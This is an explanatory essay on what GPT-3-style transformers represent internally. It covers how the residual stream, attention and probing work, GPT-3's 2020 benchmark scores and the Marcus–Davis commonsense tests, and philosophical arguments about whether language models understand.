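# What GPT-3-style language models represent internally, and why their apparent understanding raises the question

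## How a GPT-style transformer works and what counts as an internal representation

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. It writes essays, answers questions and completes sums by repeatedly choosing one piece and adding it to the end. GPT-3 is a kind of neural network called a transformer, as are the later models behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's engineers wrote GPT-3's training procedure, but nobody wrote the rules that the trained network uses to predict the next piece of text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

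Researchers in mechanistic interpretability record the numbers inside a network while it processes a text, and try to find out whether those numbers represent anything, such as the subject of a sentence or the position in a game. This requires some knowledge of how the network works and a definition of "represent" specific enough that an experiment could show the numbers don't meet it.

### From text to next-token probabilities

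The opening example in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is the unfinished sentence "A report about the Impressionists". The next word should be "has", not "have", although the nearest noun is plural. To predict "has", something in the network must carry forward the information that "report" is singular.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The pieces need not mean anything. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The Impressionists sentence might become six tokens, with the last word split into "Impression" and "ists".

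Each token number picks out one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, in GPT-3 a list of 12,288 numbers. The model adds a second vector for the token's position, without which it would have little to go on for word order. From here six vectors run through the network side by side. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and every layer changes it in two steps, both of them additions:

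$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors from the layer below, Attn for the attention heads of layer $\ell$, and MLP for its second block, the multi-layer perceptron. The formulas leave out a rescaling step before each block. The vector at the top is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

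Only the attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and adds up what it finds there:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(h_i W_Q)\cdot(h_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV}$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1, and $d$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head takes information from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. In the example, a suitable head at the final token "ists" would put most of its weight on "report" and copy the information that the noun is singular.

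The MLP block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each with an input pattern $w^{in}_u$ and an output vector $w^{out}_u$, and it adds $\sum_u g(h' \cdot w^{in}_u)\, w^{out}_u$ to the stream. The function $g$ keeps a neuron's activation near zero unless the vector $h'$ matches its input pattern well enough. According to Barez and colleagues, attention routes information, and MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

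After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "has" scores 2 points more than "have", it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum, and Ferrando and colleagues show how to split it into the direct contributions of each head and MLP block.

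Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give GPT-3's dimensions:

| Property | GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Parameters (weights) | 175 billion |
| Layers | 96 |
| Attention heads per layer | 96, each working in 128 dimensions |
| Width of the residual stream | 12,288 |
| Neurons per MLP block | 49,152 |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens |

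The parameter count depends almost entirely on the width and the number of layers. In each layer, the attention matrices hold about 4 × 12,288² parameters and the MLP matrices hold about 8 × 12,288², or two thirds of the layer's total. That makes 1.8 billion parameters per layer and 174 billion across all 96 layers.

### Why the weights alone explain little

Anyone with all 175 billion weights and enough computers could reproduce every prediction exactly, but would still not know how the network arrives at "has". Harding argues in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that, for neural models in general, a complete low-level account of the arithmetic reveals very little about how the system handles higher-level properties, such as whether a noun is singular.

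Training is part of the reason. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average of $-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{tokens so far})$ over the training text, and any mechanism that lowers this average can serve. On the Impressionists sentence, training penalises a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun, but it treats a network that matches the verb to the first noun the same as one that works out the grammar. Other sentences would separate those two, but nobody can determine from the objective how many such sentences the training text contains or how much they affect the average. Keller and Eisenmann observe that researchers fail to predict many behaviours of these models even from the objective, data and architecture together.

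The other difficulty is that there is no reason to expect a single number in the residual stream vector, such as the 500th, to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, the model would behave exactly as before. Single neurons are more likely to be meaningful, since $g$ acts on each of them separately, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

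### Three tests, and the possibility of error

In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation at all. The philosophers Harding and Yetman (2025, *Representation in large language models*) object that if the word is used this way, the claim that a model represents grammar is true of every model and explains nothing. Their own conditions for representation differ in detail, but an experimenter can turn them into tests of decoding, use and content, each harder to pass than the one before.

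The decoding test requires that an activation carry information about the property. Researchers record activations for many sentences, label each sentence (singular or plural, say), and train a small classifier, a probe, to predict the label from the activation. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, traces it to work from 2015 on word vectors. In the language of information theory, the activation $h$ carries

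$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

about the property $Z$, where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can never fall below $H(Z \mid h)$. A successful probe therefore guarantees a minimum of information. A failed one guarantees nothing, because the information may sit there in a form that the probe could not pick up.

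To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove it, disturb the rest as little as they can, and check whether the output gets worse. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto that carries information about the ink the printer had in stock. The map does not represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate.

For the content test, researchers change the activation from one value of the property to another, and the output has to change as the new value predicts, not merely get worse. Changing singular to plural, for example, should change "has" to "have". Harding repeats a referee's example to show that a worse prediction isn't always enough even for the use test. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number brings both to 50%, that is evidence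 that the model uses it. If the model instead gives "was" 99%, the prediction is worse, but the result has no bearing on singular and plural.

Philosophers commonly add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Harding imagines BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggesting that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word. It also predicts that if researchers overwrite the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, the model should rate the sentence as more acceptable. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information doesn't allow for error, since a signal carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Mutual information, the quantity in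 the formula above, is an average over many sentences, so it allows for errors on individual ones.

Yetman would leave the condition out. A map with correct highways and nonsense everywhere else works for a driver who keeps to the highways, while a perfect map read with the compass reversed leads the driver astray every time, so a map's overall accuracy doesn't determine whether the driver succeeds. This seems right as an argument about definitions, but errors are too useful in experiments to give up. Suppose that, on sentences with singular subjects, a probe reads "plural" from an activation exactly when the model goes on to write "have". The activation is then following the model's own processing, because a probe that had only picked up the subject's true number from the input would not show that pattern.

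### A direction in two dimensions

Probes and interventions both usually work with directions. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and suppose that these (invented) activations appeared just before the verb in four sentences:

| Sentence | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, short | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Singular subject, long | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |
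| Plural subject, short | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Plural subject, long | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

The singular activations average (4, 2) and the plural ones (2, 2). The difference between these means is (2, 0), which points along the first axis, in the direction (1, 0). We score a new activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. The fairly short Impressionists sentence might give (3.5, 1.5). Its score is 3.5, which is above the midpoint of 3, so it falls on the singular side. To intervene, we subtract the whole difference from (3.5, 1.5) and get (1.5, 1.5), which is where a plural sentence of the same length would lie. If the network uses this direction for number, it should now assign "have" a higher probability than "has".

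The mean difference is a mediocre probe here. Two of the four sentences score exactly 3, because length also affects the first coordinate. The direction (1, −1) cancels out length and separates the classes perfectly, but it is a worse direction to push along because the push also changes length. Subtracting just enough of it to reach the plural score of 0 turns (3.5, 1.5) into (2.5, 2.5), which represents a plural sentence that is also much longer.

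Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this gap in real models, with a family of directions that runs from one kind to the other:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is the mean difference, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class. In the toy example, the direction is $(1+\lambda,\,-1)$, which approaches (1, −1) as $\lambda$ goes to zero and turns towards (1, 0) as $\lambda$ grows. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, comparing directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that changed the output most were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already found that the mean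 difference classified true and false statements about as well as trained probes and had more effect on the output.

All this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write one version as $h = \sum_i c_i$, with one vector per concept. They show that a plain sum loses order, so the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 get the same representation. They fix this by binding each item to its position before adding. The weak version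 has plenty of support and is enough for most experiments with probes and interventions, but the strong version remains unproven.

### Why decoding alone is weak evidence

If the layers above the toy activation used only its second coordinate, which takes the values 1 and 3 for both singular and plural sentences, the network would not use the difference between singular and plural. A probe on the full activation would still tell them apart without error. This happens in practice. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's task did not require. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available and used information as well established.

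In a space of 12,288 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any 12,000 activations under any labels, even labels assigned by coin flips. So only the probe's score on sentences outside its training set is evidence that the activations represent what the labels describe.

Even a probe that does well on new sentences may be detecting something that only correlates with the intended property. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes used the activations of Meta's LLaMA model to sort true statements from false ones, with accuracies between 72% and 97%. On negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, for some probes to below chance. Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that these probes may have detected how probable the model finds the text, rather than whether it is true. In their statements of the form "the city of Paris is in France", truth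 correlates strongly with that probability (r = 0.85). When the statements are negated, the correlation becomes negative (r = −0.63), because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in".

Interventions can show whether a model uses the information in its activations. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples, then had it label as true or false the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, stored the residual stream vectors, and copied them into the Chicago run one at a time, each at a single position and layer. Vectors over the city's name shifted the answer, as expected. So did vectors over the end of the statement and its full stop, where there is no city name. Those positions are therefore a good place to look for a representation of truth. But a copied vector carries every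 difference between the two runs at that position and layer, so the swap alone cannot show which property shifted the answer.

Removing parts of a model has the same weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes an experiment that removed the attention heads most essential to a linguistic property from GPT-2 and measured how much its predictions worsened, with the caveat that these heads may also carry other information. A direction that passes every test may still be only one of several with the same effect. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction that researchers found steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Finding it does not rule out other structures elsewhere in the network that do the same thing.

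### The models that stood in for GPT-3

All these methods need access to a model's activations. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a paid service and never published its weights, so outside researchers turned to other models. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, was the obvious choice. According to Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 has the same architecture, except that some of its layers restrict attention to nearby tokens. GPT-2 is much smaller, though. Its biggest version has 1.5 billion parameters, and its smallest has 144 attention heads, compared with GPT-3's 9,216. In 2021 the research group EleutherAI released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Meta's LLaMA family followed, and researchers now have many open-weight models to choose from. Sadeghi and Becker used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, while Zhang and McCoy included OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Elhage and colleagues instead analyzed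 toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks.

Researchers can test how well findings transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of their models, using only neutral text, and used the map to transfer directions from one model to the other. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The mean difference kept less of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs, although nine pairs were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. These models were similar in size, and generalizing across sizes calls for more care. Marks and Tegmark compared statements that one number is larger than another with statements that it is smaller. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, true and false separated along opposite directions for the two kinds of statement, but in the 70-billion-parameter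 version they separated along a common direction.

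## What GPT-3 could do in 2020 and why its answers could not show whether it understood

People began to ask what GPT-3 represents because it did well at tasks nobody had specifically trained it for. In 2020 Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on more than two dozen sets of questions. They put each task into the prompt and did not change the models' weights. A zero-shot prompt contained at most an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt added as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

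### Scores that rose with size and with examples

LAMBADA is a collection of passages that each lack their last word, and a reader needs the whole passage to guess it. Given only the passage, GPT-3 predicted the word correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model. The task is hard partly because the passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a model also gives some probability to longer endings. Brown and colleagues therefore rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved examples before each one, which raised GPT-3's accuracy to 86.4%. The same change lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0%, so the benefit from examples on this task depended on model size.

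Examples helped on most other tasks too. On SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 58.2% with no examples, 68.9% with one and 73.2% with 32 per test. The effect of size is clearest in the few-shot scores (all in percent):

| Task | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | GPT-3 (175 billion) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 22.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 68.0 (best earlier model) |
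| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.0 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 (a system that could search documents) |
| SAT analogies | 30.5 | 53.5 | 65.2 | 57 (average college applicant) |
| Adversarial inference, round 1 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 33 (guessing) |
| Restoring reversed words | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

GPT-3 also wrote news articles. Brown and colleagues gave it 25 real headlines with their subtitles, and asked about 80 Americans per model whether each article was written by a person or a machine. Readers judged correctly 52% of the time for GPT-3, barely above chance, compared with 76% for the smallest model and 86% for a deliberately bad one. Articles of around 500 words were just as hard to tell apart. For one article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of the judgements were right. But GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, and Brown and colleagues list factual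 errors among the signs that can reveal an article was generated. Readers who didn't know the facts could judge little besides the style, so the experiment measured whether GPT-3 could write like a journalist.

GPT-3 did poorly on two tests that involve comparing pieces of text. In the word-in-context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, and none did well. In the adversarial inference test, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the questions come from a search for ones that models get wrong. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on its three rounds. Brown and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be the cause of these weak results. Attention in GPT-3 covers only the current token and earlier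 ones, so the vectors over the first sentence can't include information from the second. GPT-3 may also have failed on reversed words because its input consists of tokens, which mostly span several letters, rather than individual letters.

Neither a bad score nor a good one shows whether a model has the relevant knowledge. GPT-3 scored 82.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, which was better than any earlier model. Yet Brown and colleagues noticed that it had special difficulty with questions such as whether cheese will melt if someone puts it in the fridge.

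GPT-3 may have scored well because it had seen the test questions before. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove them from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They later found that the training data contained 132 of the 273 puzzles from a well-known pronoun test. For a quarter of the benchmarks, their deliberately strict check flagged more than half of the questions. When they recalculated the scores without the flagged questions, most hardly changed, and the LAMBADA score changed by less than half a point. GPT-3 is therefore unlikely to have got most of its results by memorising answers, but it could still have used some method that falls short of understanding. Brown and colleagues could not say whether the examples in a prompt teach GPT-3 a new task or help it recognise one from training, and thought that this probably varied between tasks.

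### Grape juice and the dining table

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of the claims made for such models, looked for prompts that GPT-3 would fail on. In one prompt from *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), someone pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. The person has a cold and can't smell anything, but is thirsty and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 proposed removing the door, cutting it in half with a table saw, and taking off the top half.

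In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published the complete record of 157 runs, of which they graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. A colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access. Most prompts appear twice, once with GPT-3 always taking the most probable token (temperature 0) and once with it drawing tokens partly at random. The two runs of a prompt often received different grades. In the random run of a prompt about a table, for example, GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart, which counts as a success.

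In two runs, GPT-3 continued a prompt about a child whose mother was in Barcelona at the birth and whose father was in Tokyo. At temperature 0, it wrote that the child was born in Barcelona, and with random sampling it wrote Tokyo. Marcus and Davis marked the first as a success and the second as a failure to grasp that babies are born near their mothers. But the two texts are identical up to the name of the city, so the network had the same activations at that point and computed the same scores for Barcelona and Tokyo. Only the method of choosing between them differed. If the network represented where the mother was at that point, it did so in both runs.

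Marcus and Davis nevertheless drew conclusions about the mechanism. GPT-3, they wrote, "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They explained the grape juice answer by saying that phrases like "You are now dead" often follow phrases like the end of the prompt. This may be right, but they had no measurement that could confirm it. They also reported that a longer prompt, which introduced the story as a question about dangerous and safe mixtures and offered two answers, got the correct reply that the mixture is safe. Their objection was that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That is a fair complaint about reliability, and it would be a good reason not to take medical advice from GPT-3. It has less force as evidence about what GPT-3 represents, since the same information could be present under both wordings and only affect the output under one. (With two options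 to choose from, the correct reply is weak evidence as well.)

The tally has a more basic problem, which Marcus and Davis disclosed. They first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it answered reasonably, keeping no record of them, so nobody knows how many there were. They called the resulting numbers "essentially meaningless". A blogger who analysed the record pointed out that if AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had behaved identically, every prompt in the published set would have been a failure.

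The same blogger objected to the grading. In one prompt a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt was already just as unrealistic. GPT-3 had learned to continue texts of all kinds. Many of these prompts address the reader as "you", as text adventures do, and sudden death is normal in a text adventure. Framing questions differently could also change the results. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took questions that Marcus had used to trip up GPT-2 and embedded them in a conversation with a "Stephen Hawking" who always answers correctly. GPT-3 handled all of them well. Marcus and Davis's examples establish that GPT-3 was unreliable, but they can't establish how often it failed or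 why.

Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to the newest version of GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one questionable one and one wrong one. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that retesting only the failures can detect improvement but not decline. If a model answered every prompt correctly half the time at random, it would get about half of its old failures right on a second try without having changed. Davis and Marcus reran the whole set, now 80 prompts, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, and they also found that the remaining errors were subtler and that the new version rarely wandered off the subject. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs were on a log after two of the six left and three joined, the 2020 version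 had correctly written "seven" and the 2022 version wrote "5".

It was unclear what had changed inside the model. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples from about 40 contractors. This might have improved its representation of drinks and doorways, or only made it more likely to treat a prompt as a question than as the start of a story. The failed prompts had also been on the web since August 2020, along with comments on what a good answer would be, so later training text may have included them. One sceptic saw his own trick questions get better answers overnight and, after looking closely at the answers, concluded that OpenAI's staff were writing replies by hand. OpenAI denied it, and he later accepted that he had been mistaken.

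### Successors and their scores

Most of these tests are now too easy for GPT-3's successors. Keller and Eisenmann report that SuperGLUE no longer separates the best models, that a system trained for formal mathematics performed at silver-medal level in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that language models reached gold-medal level in 2025. As of late 2026, models are proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. These results leave little doubt about what the models can do, but explanations of how they do it have not kept up. A model's errors are clues to how it works, as a child's wrong sums are to a teacher, but a model with a perfect score makes none. Two models can both score 100% while solving a test in quite different ways. Larger training sets also make it harder to rule out that a model was trained on a very similar question.

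Tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, show why a model's answers are hard to interpret. In a classic test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child or model must say what this person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did as well as people on such tasks, though critics suspected that it had memorised them. For another study that year, an assistant wrote 40 new tasks to prevent this, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman had made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as though the label had misled them. Ullman concluded that these models probably don't have theory of mind. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt stated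 that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. They argued that the models could keep track of beliefs but had failed to take this fact into account. Both explanations fit the original wrong answers, and each added test question narrows the possibilities a little without showing what the model computes.

### Tables, rooms and parrots

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored table. The table has an entry for every possible conversation up to that point, and the machine's makers have filled in a sensible reply to each. For as long as the table covers the conversation, the machine replies as sensibly as an intelligent person would. Most people would agree that it understands nothing, since it only looks up replies, so good answers alone do not guarantee understanding.

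One reply is that no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts, hundreds of millions of times the number of weights in GPT-3. GPT-3 therefore cannot be Block's machine, and to answer a wide range of new questions it has to use the same weights for many cases.

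This undermines the inference from Block's machine to GPT-3, but not Block's argument itself, which only needs the machine to be conceivable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a sceptical view on which language models are practical approximations of the machine, relying on counts of which words follow which, or on a large collection of shallow rules. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models contain some of this, citing work showing that models memorise stretches of training text and learn statistics about short word sequences. Block's thought experiment can't settle whether a particular network contains anything more, because that is a question about the network itself.

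John Searle went further in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching and copying the characters. He passes out answers that Chinese speakers find perfectly good, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

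The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only a component. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and if anything in the room does, it is the whole system of man, rules and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and follow it in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say the memorised system is still distinct from the man and could understand Chinese even if he doesn't. From there, the two sides mostly have different intuitions about the case.

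Searle's argument is awkward for an investigation of GPT-3 because it applies equally to every program, whatever the program does inside. On Searle's view, a rulebook that amounts to Block's table gives the man no less understanding than one that has him keep notes on who is where in a story and consult them before he answers. Those notes could pass all three tests for representation. Researchers could read the characters' locations from them, destroy them and see the answers get worse, or change a character's location in them from the kitchen to the garden and get answers about the garden. Searle may be right that all this falls short of understanding, particularly if understanding requires consciousness. But his argument gives no reason to expect that researchers will find no representations inside a language model, and nothing they find there could count against the argument.

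In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model strings together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic parrot" became the sceptics' best-known phrase. Marcus and Davis had similarly described GPT-3 as cutting and pasting. Unlike Searle's argument, this account is at least partly a claim about a mechanism, so it can turn out to be wrong.

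In an informal experiment, Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that a "Burringo" is a car with very fast acceleration and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a Burringo in the family's garage, which the father takes to work each day. It can't have copied a sentence about Burringos, since they don't exist. On the parrot view, it could have copied a sentence about another car and changed the noun, but it would still somehow have had to treat "Burringo" as a word that can replace a car's name, having seen only the definition. That requires something like a category of cars, and whether GPT-3 has one is again a question about its activations. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) makes a similar point more generally, arguing that language models differ from parrots because they have "rich, causal, and structured internal states".

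### The octopus and the meaning of words

Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had set out the reasoning behind the parrot phrase a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what somebody intends to communicate with it. They argue that a language model can't learn meaning, even in principle, because its training data contain only the form and not the intent.

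They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus listens in on the cable and learns to predict the replies so well that it can produce suitable ones itself. But it has never seen anything the two people talk about. It may use the word "coconut" faultlessly, but knowing which words go with "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut from a pile of objects.

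The octopus cannot pick out the objects that words refer to, but Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning depends less on this ability than Bender and Koller assume. "Justice" has no object that anyone could point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist. Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps that are made of clear glass, too small to see, or only available online, and people would recognise them all as stamps without having considered them before. Roughly, something is a stamp because somebody pays for it so that a letter gets delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and text contains evidence of those relations.

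Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering the relations from text alone to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's position. The measurements contain no forces, but gravity produced them, so a good enough explanation of them leads back to gravity. Human concepts similarly produced the text, so a good enough explanation of the text could lead back to those concepts. They cite a 2021 study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour (which colours are close to which).

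Colours also show the limit of this reply. Suppose the hues are arranged evenly in a circle. Rotating the circle doesn't change the relations between neighbours, so those relations alone can't determine which point is red. A few examples that tie words to actual colours would settle it. According to Piantadosi and Hill, another study, from 2021, found that after a few such examples, language models could line up the structure they had learned with the real one. This suggests that the octopus may be missing much less than Bender and Koller supposed, perhaps just a few examples linking words to things, but it is still missing something. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories on which meaning comes from inference need to connect language with the world somewhere. Piantadosi and Hill don't deny this. They count reference as one part of a word's role,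 important for some words and absent for others.

A model's words might also be connected to the world through other people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument for this by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen. Most people have never met the mathematician Peano, but they can refer to him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history that leads back to him. Models learn from that community's writing, so their words might refer to things in the same way. Bender and Koller could answer that reading a community's messages isn't enough to belong to it, and that their octopus did only that. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

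If meaning lies in the relations between a model's internal states, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, then determining what the model means by a word requires examining those states, not just its architecture, training data or objective. On this view, the "form alone" argument fails because it starts from the training data. Piantadosi and Hill's own optimism has a similar weakness, since it rests largely on how well models do at tasks that require knowledge of how concepts relate. Good performance on such tasks is at best indirect evidence about the internal states, for the same reasons that apply to GPT-3's benchmark scores.

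### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz try to specify what researchers would have to find in a network to show that it understands. They start from an idea common among philosophers who write about understanding, that it consists in grasping how things are connected. Someone who understands an engine, for example, sees how its parts depend on each other, which someone who has only memorised facts about it may not. They distinguish three kinds of connection and associate each with a kind of structure that researchers could look for.

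*Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. A text might refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, describe it as an orange bridge in San Francisco, or mention it in Japanese. A model has a concept of the bridge, in this sense, if it has a feature that responds to all of these. Researchers also have to check that the feature's strongest responses occur only for this bridge, because a feature that responded just as strongly to other bridges would be a feature for bridges in general. The model might still never use a feature that passes both checks, so researchers also change the feature's strength to see whether the model's output changes. When researchers at Anthropic turned such a feature far up in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the model described itself as the bridge.

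The next tier is *state-of-the-world understanding*, which involves factual connections between concepts. Beckmann and Queloz's example is that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. A model might produce that sentence because the words often occur together. To show that it connects the two concepts, researchers would have to find the step where the network gets from one feature to the other, alter it, and check whether answers to differently worded questions change together. This tier also includes tracking changes. If someone in a story moves the keys from the table to a drawer, some activation should represent the keys' current location, and overwriting that activation should make the model continue as if the keys were somewhere else.

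*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with one rule that generates them. The evidence for it is a compact circuit that also gives the right result for cases outside the training data. Beckmann and Queloz point to a phenomenon called grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, does poorly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts to get them right. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as one would expect if a short procedure had replaced a long list. The rise in accuracy shows in the network's outputs, but researchers have to examine the circuit to learn what the procedure is and whether it corresponds to a principle that people would recognise.

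The tiers divide the vague question of whether GPT-3 understood the grape juice story into more specific ones. Did GPT-3 have a feature for grape juice that also responded to "juice from Concord grapes"? Was that feature connected to anything about what people can safely drink? Did the network contain a general procedure for working out what happens when someone swallows a mixture, or only separate associations for bleach, suntan lotion and so on? GPT-3 might well have had the feature and the connection and still have written "You are now dead", because a cruder association with the last few sentences outweighed them.

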